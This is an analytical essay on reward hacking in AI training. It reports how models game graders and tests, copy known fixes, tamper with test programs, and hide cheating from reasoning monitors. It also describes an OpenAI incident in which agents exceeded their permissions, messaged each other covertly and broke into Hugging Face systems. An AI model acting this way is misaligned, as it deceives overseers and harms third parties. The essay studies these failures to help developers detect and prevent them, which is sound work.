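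Ordinary accuracy tests seldom reveal such weaknesses. Real test sets contain few random words or bare colons, so a grader can fail on all of them and lose hardly any accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B judged 94.3% of the answers correctly on a standard benchmark for verifiers, although it accepted two thirds of the empty answers. Alaofi and colleagues found a similar problem with agreement scores, which measure how often a model and a person give the same verdict. Models with higher scores tended to be harder to fool, but the basic prompt produced good scores and still left models much more vulnerable.

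Training can also fail to expose a grader's weaknesses. The off-the-shelf verifier in Huang and colleagues' experiment accepted 23.6% of empty symbols when they tested it directly, but their policy never exploited it. They suspect that the policy wasn't capable enough. Another possibility, given the inequality above, is that honest answers earned more reward. Under either explanation, a stronger policy could still exploit the grader, as could the same policy on a harder set of problems.

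An exploit for one grader may also work on others. Zhao and colleagues' ten empty responses worked on models from several companies, whereas Bukharin and colleagues' exploits mostly failed on reward models other than their original target. The empty responses probably transfer better because they are generic. A developer can at least check for them easily, without training an attacker.

### Whether a patch generalises

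A patch to a hand-written rule usually covers only the cases its author thought of. Adding a minutes-to-hours conversion to a checker doesn't help it handle angles in degrees and radians, and many of the written patches in Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations were just as narrow. A learned grader might instead learn what several patches have in common, as Armstrong hoped.

Zhao and colleagues' repair comes fairly close to this. They took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer them, kept only the first sentence of each answer and labelled it as wrong. These sentences usually restated the task without solving it. The researchers then trained a new verifier on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. The new verifier accepted almost none of the ten test responses, even though none of those responses appeared among the new examples.

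Most of this improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, as the last three rows of the table show. The patch's 20,000 extra examples then reduced it to 0.1%. The patch mattered more in the worst cases. On one set of general reasoning questions, the verifier accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time without the patch and 0.1% with it. The new examples were all sentences, so the patch also worked on a rather different kind of empty answer. But a fixed list of ten responses is an easier test than a policy that keeps searching, and a verifier could reject all ten while still accepting a more unusual response.

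Fine-tuning made Zhao and colleagues' verifier safer but made Huang and colleagues' more vulnerable. One likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues' verifier gives a direct yes or no, as xVerify does, while Huang and colleagues' writes out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that an exploit can steer this reasoning. They also added the question to the prompt for their trained verifiers, which may have increased the vulnerability. When Zhao and colleagues left the question out, Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate for empty answers on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. The model may have been checking whether the correct answer fitted the question, with little regard to the response.

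Vo and colleagues tested a patch for keyword stuffing and then tried to evade it. They started with PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove text planted to influence a verdict. It removed planted instructions in any language but missed most planted queries, which don't look like instructions. When the researchers told it to look for queries too, it removed nearly all the exact copies but missed some reworded ones.

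That is displacement, though the reworded queries had little effect on the scores. With the filter in place, GPT-OSS overrated 19–23% of the passages containing them, compared with 19% or 22% of untouched passages (the paper gives both figures). Irrelevant text written to resemble a natural passage worked better on the other model, Qwen3-32B, which overrated 28–35% of those passages, compared with 23% or 26% of untouched ones. The filter therefore removed most of the benefit of copying the query, but a different exploit still worked on one of the two models.

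### What a patch damages

The fourth prediction is that patches also hurt honest work, and the evidence on learned graders is mixed. Zhao and colleagues' extra examples could have made their verifier too ready to reject answers. Its accuracy was slightly lower with the patch on one standard benchmark (94.5% compared with 95.0%) but higher on a harder one (84.4% compared with 82.5%), and its agreement with human judges barely changed. The patch apparently did no general damage, perhaps because a complete answer seldom looks like an opening sentence.

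The PromptArmor filter sometimes removed or altered legitimate content in passages that contained no planted text. It has to identify which words don't belong in a passage, whereas the patched verifier still reads the whole answer. Leaving out the question also has a drawback, because a grader can compare two numbers without it but can't judge answers to many general reasoning questions.

Loosening a fixed rule to accept more honest work can also let in exploits. Huang and colleagues' second check was meant to accept correct answers that strict rules rejected. On a fixed test, the hybrid verifiers accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers and stayed more than 98% precise. In training, however, one version accepted single symbols and gibberish. A developer who loosens a strict rule therefore needs to search for exploits again, even if the looser rule does better on ordinary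 answers.

### Whether anyone can see why a score was given

Google's engineers can open a debugging window that lists the top ten results with each one's total score and its score on every main signal. They can also compare any two results signal by signal. If a bad page ranks first, they can see which signals put it there. DeepRank is harder to explain. At the trial, Nayak was confident that it had learned something about language and the world, but said he would be "hard-pressed" to state clearly what.

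A language model that grades answers can at least explain its verdict, but the explanation may not give the real cause, and asking for one doesn't reliably make the grader safer. Zhao and colleagues had two models reason before judging and took the majority verdict from five attempts. The average rate at which Qwen2.5 72B accepted empty answers fell from 66.8% to 50.9%, but the rate for the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. Examining the model's internals may work better. The Auditor did this with a reward model's activations, though it didn't tell the developer what the exploit was.

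Google has kept some of both approaches. Nayak reported that engineers could break DeepRank's output into signals resembling the traditional ones, and that combining the two kinds improved results. AI developers could do something similar by asking a learned grader several narrow questions and adding up the answers with a visible formula. A policy might still fool the grader on each question, but the developer could see which score had suddenly risen. By January 2025, however, Google was redesigning its search system from scratch with language models in a larger role, so its preference for signals that engineers can read may not last.

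## What happened when cheating was patched in large training runs

AI developers have published most about patching cheats in the training of coding agents, models that read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. To build a task, developers take a real software project with a bug that somebody has already fixed, restore the project to its state before the fix, and reward the agent if its repair passes the tests that came with the real fix. These tests are about as hard to pass with gibberish as the strict mathematics checkers. But the agent may find the real fix in the project's recorded history, on the web or in a leftover copy on the same machine, and a copied fix passes the tests just as one the agent worked out would.

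### Blocking the way to the answers

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, February 2026) describes a short sequence of patches. Before training, the developers removed the parts of each project's history that were known to reveal later fixes. Later in training, the agents found other ways to get the same information, such as reconnecting the project to its online copy or downloading it again. The developers left network access on because agents also need it to install software and read documentation. They blocked any command that combined the project's web address with a tool for fetching data, and told the agent what it had done wrong.

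This is a plain case of displacement, since the agents looked for the same answers by a different route. The Qwen team reports that the new rule "effectively eliminated" the cheating, but it bases this on reading sessions by hand and doesn't give the number of sessions or the rate of cheating before and after. A rule that matches particular words is also a narrow patch, like many in Liu and colleagues' simulated regulations.

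In June the team published a much fuller account, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), of training the model Qwen-Turbo. The developers had again removed later changes from the projects' histories, and had disabled the network for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of the training sessions then looked for seven kinds of suspicious behaviour. Across all sessions, the agent passed the tests 60.0% of the time.

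| Behaviour | Share of sessions | Sessions that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Writing code to suit the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
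| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Only looking up the fix and retrieving a copy were associated with above-average success. The Qwen team infers that cleaning the environments had reduced the advantage of the other five. That may be right, but an agent is probably more likely to try a shortcut when it is stuck on a hard task, so a shortcut could help without raising the pass rate above average. If these sessions would have passed only 30% of the time without a shortcut, a pass rate of 56.6% would mean that the shortcut helped a great deal. Comparing sessions on the same task would give a better answer.

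### A monitor for whole sessions

The Qwen team concluded that it could not remove every shortcut in advance, because some depend on what the agent decides to look for. It therefore built a monitor that reads the record of a whole session, covering commands, network connections, files opened or edited, and the final repair. The monitor has a list of patterns, each specifying the evidence to look for, what the agent might learn from that behaviour, and how to respond. When a session matches a high-risk pattern, the training algorithm penalises the behaviour even if the repair passes the tests.

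The list grows during training. After each stretch of training, the developers sample sessions from the latest policy, favouring those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI agent reviews these sessions for new shortcuts. If a new shortcut keeps appearing, the developers add it to the list and use the updated monitor for the next stretch.

They then tested the model on three sets of software tasks, comparing it with a version trained without the monitor. The averages were:

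| Result | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean successes | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Successes obtained by monitored shortcuts | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All successes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Sessions with a monitored shortcut, successful or not | 37.76% | 1.31% |

With the monitor, the total success rate fell by nearly 8 percentage points, but clean successes rose by about 20 points because many more sessions were clean. The test results alone would have made the monitor look harmful. If the sessions that were already clean kept the same success rate, about 56% of those that switched from shortcuts to clean work succeeded, compared with 76% of sessions that had used shortcuts. The unmonitored model was therefore cheating on many tasks that it could probably have solved honestly.

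These figures are limited because the same monitor defines "clean". A successful session counts as clean if it matches no pattern on the monitor's list, so any unlisted cheating counts as honest work. The fall in total successes is modest evidence against the worst case. If the model had replaced its old shortcuts with unlisted ones that worked just as well, the total should have stayed near 69%. But it could have moved to shortcuts that work less often, and the reviewer may miss those that seldom recur. Settling this would take a second detector that had no part in training, as it would for concealment in general.

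The comparison also gives some of the best evidence from a large developer for the first prediction, that every fixed rule is eventually exploited. In the unmonitored run, the share of sessions that passed the tests could stay high while clean successes fell sharply late in training. The experiments don't establish the Qwen team's broader conclusion that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, because they cover a few kinds of task and the environments still contained leaks. A test suite may stay effective much longer if there is no existing answer for the model to find.

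For web pages, the team replaced the grader instead of penalising the exploit. The old grader judged source code and screenshots, and models learned to raise their scores by writing more and more code. The new grader planned clicks and other actions, ran them in a real browser and judged the results. Models trained with it got higher test scores, and the length of their code stayed stable. Padding the code did less to raise their scores because the new grader relied on how the page behaved.

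### How many patches one run may need

Other developers have also found many leaks. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers checked their environments before training and still merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during one run. This figure overstates the number of exploits, because some fixes probably repaired broken tasks, such as problems with no description. Even so, a careful check before training caught only part of what a capable policy would run into.

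*Maco-RL* (2026) and *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describe much the same shortcuts and patches. Agents recovered fixes from a project's history or from other copies of its code, and the developers removed or hid those sources. In *Agent Lightning v1.0*, they also blocked all network access except to approved services. The Qwen team had rejected a similar broad patch because of what honest agents would lose. Neither paper measures how much cheating continued after the patches, so they provide less direct evidence of displacement than the two Qwen reports.

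Hiding only the information that is known to leak often isn't enough. In preliminary experiments, *AuraForge* (2026) hid only the changes containing the reference solution, but agents kept using the rest of the project's history. Developers add a feature over many changes, so it's hard to tell which ones reveal the answer. Some agents also found published copies of the software on the same machine, including in files bundled with their own tools. All of this happened during testing, where the prompt explicitly forbade looking for the reference solution.

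A developer can also look for leaks before the policy finds them. For *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers had an agent search each environment for known and new ways to cheat. It found many that they had not seen during training and that their existing clean-up had missed. They fixed these and repeated the search until the agent could no longer cheat in any environment. This applies the logic of adversarial training to the environment instead of the reward model, and it has the same limit. The search ends when this agent fails, but a stronger one might still succeed. *Avalon-M1* lists a MiMo coding environment among those that still contained reference solutions, although that environment may not have been through the search.

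*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a similar cycle in which each repair pushes the attacking agent towards exploits it had not revealed before. Many tasks had several different exploits. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from an audit in which three leading models were told to look for exploits in 1,860 tasks. A developer who checks only whether the original exploit still works will therefore tend to overrate a patch.

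Patches can still work. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), making the environments harder to exploit cut the rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models solved as many tasks as before. That counts against the fourth prediction, that patches also hurt honest work, at least for patches that restrict access to things an honest agent doesn't need.

### Cheating in training and cheating in tests

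Training reinforces shortcuts that succeed. Blocking an exploit during training removes its reward, so further training can teach the policy to stop trying it. A test doesn't change the model, so cheating there reflects the habits the model already has and what the test lets it do. If an exploit is blocked only in a test, it no longer succeeds, but the model may keep trying it in every session.

In June 2026 the coding company Cursor audited how a leading model, Claude Opus 4.8, performed on the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read 731 sessions run at the model's highest effort setting. It judged that 63% of the successful sessions had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the projects' histories and blocked most of the internet, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.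 Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop in the comparison, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it harder to dismiss the audit as marketing.

The 63% figure can make the model look less capable than it was. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score of 87, but the score fell by only 14 points under the stricter setting. If that setting prevented all copying, the model could solve without copying roughly three quarters of the tasks for which it had retrieved fixes. Many of the shortcuts in the Qwen results also turned out to be unnecessary. The 14-point drop may still overstate the benefit of copying, because the restrictions also removed honest uses of the internet.

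Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested what models do when there is no existing fix to find. He chose 20 hard tasks from three large software projects, removed later changes from the histories, blocked the network and let the models read files but not change them. Eight models from five developers each tried every task three times. Nearly all of them looked for an existing fix, most often on the harder tasks. Some moved from the project's history to its underlying storage and then to the rest of the machine. In one session, closing off the alternatives did lead to honest work, as the model tried to download the fix, failed, looked for another copy and finally worked out a repair.

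Gui interprets these searches as a habit the models learned in training environments that leaked. His tests can't establish this because he didn't observe the training, but another experiment supports the general idea. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared two models after ordinary coding training and after training that rewarded cheating. On one test built to detect cheating, ordinary training left one model's cheating rate at 0.5% and raised the other's to 6.4%. After training that rewarded cheating, the rates were 52% and 13%. On another test, ordinary training reduced cheating in both models. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily teach a model to cheat, and much seems to depend on whether training rewards cheating.

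Gui also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline and found it almost entirely clean. The only behaviour he flagged was an inspection of installed software, which was sensible for the task. He concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem reported in earlier ones. But the same version retrieved many fixes in Cursor's audit, so a clean result in one setting is a poor guide to another. The two tests differed in their tasks, instructions and internet access, and Jain notes that attempts became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

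The contrast also suggests that models cheat more readily when it takes little effort. With open internet access, a model can easily look up a fix, so it may do so even for bugs it could repair itself. In a sealed environment, the search takes longer and usually fails, so it makes sense mainly when honest work has stalled. Making an exploit harder to use should therefore first stop cheating on tasks the model could do itself and leave the attempts on hard tasks, much as higher domain prices would have deterred spammers with thin margins.

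### What METR could measure

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has had trouble measuring their capability because of cheating. It estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 when it counted cheating as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

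Even partial cheating can have this effect. METR's estimate for a strong model depends largely on its few longest tasks. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, several of those tasks had no data left. Cheating had made the signal nearly useless for this estimate. A useless signal is one of the two outcomes that would contradict the fifth prediction, that the contest settles at a tolerated level of cheating. The signal here is a test score, not a training reward, but a developer who trained on similar long tasks would face the same difficulty.

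According to Rogero, METR's earlier report on February and March contains an even higher rate, with Claude Opus 4.6 trying to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one set of tasks. That figure comes from an early version of those tasks alone, so it doesn't measure how often the model cheats in general.

Asking a model not to cheat is the easiest patch, but it has had limited success. In METR's 2025 tests, a model cheated 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Small samples could easily produce differences of this size. Gui cites other audits in which prompts reduced cheating when they named the sources that were off limits. Specific instructions probably leave the model less room to treat a shortcut as allowed.

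### After a repair at OpenAI

The most serious case began during training at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training runs in May and June found they could misuse an internal software service to leave messages for one another and reach the internet, both without permission. By late June they had gained administrator access. On 4 July their activity crashed the service, and OpenAI's security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, withdrew exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to exchange messages through it and reach the internet. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, largely to look for answers to the test they were taking.

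The agents regained the same abilities by other means within days, which is in a sense strong evidence for displacement. But the repair wasn't really aimed at this behaviour. The people who led the response in July didn't know about the messages, although another team at OpenAI had seen signs of them in late May, and the rebuild erased them only as a side effect. A repair by someone who knew what the agents were doing would have been a fairer test.

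Difficulty mattered here too. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Many of the agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had obtained it, so they kept attacking other systems without raising their scores. A policy can evidently pursue a reward that it wrongly believes exists, so removing the real reward for an exploit may not stop it immediately.

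OpenAI later reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. Complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and testing the limits of the tools, had become more common during the run, and training had reinforced it. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitor before the review, which makes the finding more reliable but also means that whatever monitoring was in place during the run had not led anyone to stop the behaviour.

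### When the monitor reads the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenAI models that were learning to code. The models often wrote openly that they intended to cheat. In one passage that Rogero reproduces, the model considers making a check meaningless so that it will always succeed. A monitoring model that read this reasoning was much better at catching cheating than one that saw only the actions.

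The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training of this kind helped, but with too much of it the models learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating at a significant rate. This resembles cloaking, where a website shows inspectors a harmless page, except that the models learned to hide from being penalised, while a cloaked site depends on a spammer working out how the inspector operates.

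A calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose that honest work passes the tests 30% of the time, a shortcut passes 75% of the time, and the monitor cancels the reward whenever it detects cheating. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, cheating earns an average reward of 0.075, compared with 0.3 for honest work. If the model stops writing down its plans and the monitor then catches only half, cheating earns 0.375, more than honest work. The monitor has to catch more than 60% of the hidden cheating for honest work to earn more. On harder tasks, where honest work succeeds less often, it has to catch a larger share.

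Whether AI monitors can do that depends on how obvious the cheating is. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested them on 517 coding sessions, 268 of which contained cheating. The best model scored 63% when it could compare several sessions and 45% when it judged each one alone. The score averages how well the model identifies cheating and how well it identifies honest work, and random guessing would score about 50% if the two were equally common. By contrast, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that AI judges were highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added very little.

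These results are compatible, because Deshpande and colleagues deliberately generated cheating that was hard to spot. Their harder set may better show what remains after a developer has penalised the obvious cases. A monitor could therefore do well in a trial before training but much worse on the policy that training produces.

A model's written reasoning can also become misleading even when training does not penalise honesty. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), four fairly small open models learned to cheat during coding training and often disguised the cheating in their written reasoning. One still recognised the tricks as reward hacking when asked, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Telling the models not to cheat delayed and reduced the cheating but did not stop it. Keeping the monitor out of the reward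 therefore removes only one cause of concealment.

METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI does not train GPT-5.6 Sol against a monitor of its reasoning. But METR might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, since they could have learned to evade detection. A fall in detected cheating is therefore as ambiguous as a fall in detected spam. The researchers who followed counterfeit shops could at least check a fall in spam against order numbers. The nearest equivalent in training would be tests that the policy never sees and whose answers don't exist anywhere it can reach.

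The Qwen monitor also affects the reward, but it checks the agent's actions instead of its stated intentions. An agent can easily leave its plan out of its reasoning, but it can't copy a fix without opening something that contains it. Penalising actions is therefore probably less likely to teach agents only to hide their cheating. It may still lead them to copy from places that look innocent, such as the installed software in *AuraForge*.

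### Whether more capable models cheat more

Cursor's comparison suggests that newer Claude models cheat more. On a second benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the gap between scores in the ordinary and restricted settings at the highest effort was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.3 for Opus 4.7 and 9.1 for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models didn't show this rise. The gap was 3.8 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.4 for GPT-5.5 at the highest effort tested. Rogero reports that on another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, cheating rose with capability in most models but not in Claude models.

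*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models cheated less. Agents worked on 30 large programming tasks with visible tests, then were scored on hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways. The paper measured reward hacking as the gap between the two scores. Every model did almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden tests.

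This measure counts some honest failures as cheating. A weak model may build each feature properly but fail to make them work together, which produces the same gap as deliberately ignoring the hidden requirements. The researchers found clear cheating, including a 2,900-line program that had memorised the test inputs, but the average gap probably reflects ability more than willingness to cheat. The gap also grew with the size of the task, which suggests that visible tests become a weaker proxy on longer work, whatever the agent intends.

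How a model is trained may matter more than how capable it is. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, which had learned mainly from examples, cheated 0.4–0.8% of the time. R1-Zero, which had learned through reinforcement learning, cheated 12–16% of the time, even though its rewards were rule-based. Their training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. But in each pair of models from other companies, the one trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning also cheated more.

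Experiments on small models have given mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), reinforcement learning on one task raised the rate of cheating on a different coding test, from 3% to 17% in one model, and the larger and more specialised models were more vulnerable. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to cheat through reinforcement learning very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits. One likely reason for the difference is that the *Countdown-Code* models had first learned from examples, and cheating had already risen at that stage. A policy that never tries an exploit can't receive a reward for it, as in the calculation with a KL penalty.

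Capability and willingness to cheat are therefore better treated separately. The evidence is fairly consistent that more capable models can find more complicated exploits. How often they use them depends on their training, the difficulty of the task and how easy the shortcut is, with no reliable trend. Capability matters more for patching, because a patch that holds against one generation of models may fail against the next, even if the next is no more inclined to cheat. Spammers also became more skilled, but none improved as fast as these models have.

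### What developers leave out

Almost all the evidence from large training runs comes from the companies that ran them, and they choose what to publish. A developer is more likely to describe a patch that worked than one that failed or damaged the model. Lists of fixes, such as the 305 in *Avalon-M1*, don't show how many sessions had earned rewards from each exploit before somebody noticed it. Developers also have good reasons not to disclose exploits that still work. The published record probably makes individual patches look more effective than they are, and it provides little evidence of how common cheating is overall.

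Serious incidents may also stay private until another company's incident becomes public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta did not disclose until the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. An outsider who relied on published cases before July would have thought such behaviour much rarer than it was.

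Outside evaluators reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI had to approve METR's text on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked those that relied on confidential information. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, METR and Redwood Research's independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident covered only 7–13 July. The training runs in which the behaviour first appeared were in May and June.

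According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would require researchers to run the models themselves, read complete session records, interview staff and search the training data to find out how often similar incidents had occurred. The training-data search matters most for judging patches, because complete records from before and after each patch would let an outsider count how often the blocked exploit had worked, see which other exploits became more common afterwards and check whether the patch made honest sessions worse. Search engines have never given outsiders such data, and AI developers have so far published only parts of it.

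## What a developer can do to a model that a search engine cannot do to a spammer

A search engine can lower a page's rank, but it can't change the spammer, who decides what to try next and when to give up. A developer has much more control over a policy, because it chooses the starting model, the training data and the reward, and can return to an earlier copy if a run goes wrong. But a policy gets far more attempts than a spammer does, and its exploits can pass to other models.

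### When spam stops paying

The best figures on spam as a business come from email, where spammers sold much the same counterfeit goods as the shops in the search results. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues made over a hundred purchases from sites advertised in spam to find out who handled each step of a sale. Its premise is that spam stays profitable as long as it brings in more than it costs. Spammers could easily replace their hosting and domain names, but not their banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reports that banks in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia handled the payments for 95% of the products, and that spammers rarely switched banks. It also cautions that spammers had recovered from major setbacks before, and that much spam doesn't sell anything directly.

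Savage (2013), one of the paper's authors, reports the finances of this trade. An affiliate programme took the payments and shipped the goods, and independent spammers brought in customers for a commission of 25–60%. Direct costs took 70.8% of revenue and indirect costs 12.8%, which left a profit of 16.3%. If direct costs rise and fall with sales and indirect costs stay fixed, such a programme would only break even after losing about 56% of its sales. It would also only break even if its total costs rose by about a fifth. This fits the history of the search botnet, which lost far more to a crackdown on the fake antivirus trade than to Google's warnings, although search spammers may have had different margins.

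About 10% of the affiliates brought in roughly 80% of the revenue, so a defender who drives out a few of the most successful spammers removes most of the business. A policy can't go out of business, and its closest equivalent to a spammer's costs is the KL penalty.

### Choosing the starting point

*Countdown-Code* shows how much the starting point matters. The model has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each of the given numbers once and reaches a target. It can edit both the file that holds its answer and the file that tests it, and it earns the reward whenever the test passes. Of eight open models trained directly on this game, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at arithmetic under the same flawed reward. This counts against the first prediction, that every fixed rule gets exploited, at least for runs of this length.

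The researchers then gave the models worked examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini had written these, and the researchers had kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating, which o4-mini sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. Two previously honest models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, now reached cheating rates of 80–90% during reinforcement learning. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. A developer can therefore accidentally make a model much more likely to cheat, with data that has passed a check.

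The KL penalty seems to be a weaker control. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), trained four open models on programming problems with known loopholes, using three penalty strengths. All four learned to cheat at most of the settings. In two comparisons, the run with the higher penalty more often wrote reasoning that seemed to solve the problem honestly and then cheated, possibly because reasoning makes up most of the text, so changing only the final code keeps the penalty low. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a penalty can cause something like concealment even when there is no detector to hide from.

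Restoring an earlier copy of the policy erases what it has learned since then, which a search engine can never do to a spammer. But this helps only if the developer also closes the loophole, since otherwise the policy will probably find it again. Golechha and colleagues saw runs in which a cheating model's reward collapsed to almost nothing and the model then learned to cheat again, more robustly than before.

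### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Telling a model during training that a shortcut is acceptable can do some good, whereas a search engine that told spammers link farms were acceptable would get more link farms. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds a line giving this permission to the training prompt, then removes it when the model goes into use. The aim is mainly to stop cheating from making the model worse in other ways.

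The best-known test is Anthropic's study of November 2025. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic used real coding environments from its own production training and taught a model about possible cheats through synthetic documents or, in another version, through the prompt. The cheats included ending the test program early with a success code and adding a settings file to report failed tests as passes. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved badly in unrelated tests, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behaviour.

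*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that with inoculation, the model still cheated in training, but misalignment fell by 75–90%. Anthropic tested the model without the extra inoculation line, and said it had started using the method to train Claude. Ordinary safety training worked less well, removing the bad behaviour from chat-like tests but leaving up to 70% of it in tests where the model acted as an agent.

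Anthropic's proposed explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with bad character, so rewarding it for cheating also strengthens other bad traits. If the prompt permits the shortcut, taking it no longer implies bad character, so the reward does less to strengthen those traits.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same benefit with Llama 3.3 70B. Models that learned to cheat without inoculation had average misalignment scores of 0.25–0.36 across runs, while inoculated cheaters scored about the same as models that had never cheated. The researchers also tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. A model's stated view of cheating is evidently a poor guide to how cheating will change it, because this model spoke well of reward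 hacking, even in debate, but scored 0.37–0.55 after it learned to cheat, worse than without the documents.

Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation, but they did only one training run per prompt, on a model that showed little misalignment in the first place, so this is weak evidence against the method.

A more serious problem is that the bad behaviour can come back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in a particular format. They then inoculated the model by adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. In nine of ten runs, this almost eliminated the behaviour in tests without a prompt. When they put the prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some runs, an instruction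 never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the behaviour.

Anthropic's version probably has a smaller gap, because it trained the model on its own outputs, including reasoning, and because reward hacking is less strongly associated with evil than Hitler is. In another of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, misalignment under the original prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers instead of another model's. Including reasoning helped a DeepSeek model even more. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap in production models is still unclear. A user who tells a coding agent that only the tests matter could accidentally write something close to an inoculation prompt.

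Newer versions of inoculation prompting try to make the trigger harder to reach. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the sentence with a newly trained label that a user can't type. It reports less leakage than with other inoculation prompts, but typed descriptions of hardcoding still brought the cheating back in two of three models. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), ordinary synonyms for the label often worked as triggers too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to revive a behaviour, whatever their wording, put the model in an internal state close to the one it had in training. Developers might use this to search for triggers before release, whereas search engines can't inspect spammers in this way.

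### Penalties, clean data and inoculation compared

*Countdown-Code* also compares inoculation with simpler remedies, using Qwen2.5-7B, the model most susceptible to the contaminated examples. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest work differed. Removing the cheating examples beforehand worked best, with almost no cheating and about 78% of problems solved. Penalties for cheating also let honest performance keep improving. Inoculation held it back early in training, but it later partly recovered. Instructing the model not to cheat did the most damage, with a strict wording reducing correct solutions to zero and a milder one leaving them near 40%.

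The benefit of penalties carried over to other tasks. As the penalty rose, the share of solutions passing the visible tests that an AI monitor judged to be cheating fell from 0.38 to 0.15 on the coding benchmark HumanEval, and from 0.14 to 0.03 on a harder set of problems. The 0.15 on HumanEval is still five times the model's rate of 0.03 before any of this training.

Even the largest penalty only reduced the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 0.25. A failed honest attempt received nothing, so cheating still brought more reward on average on any problem that the model would solve honestly less than a quarter of the time. The developers could also detect every cheat, which is seldom possible in practice, by checking whether the model had edited the wrong part of a file.

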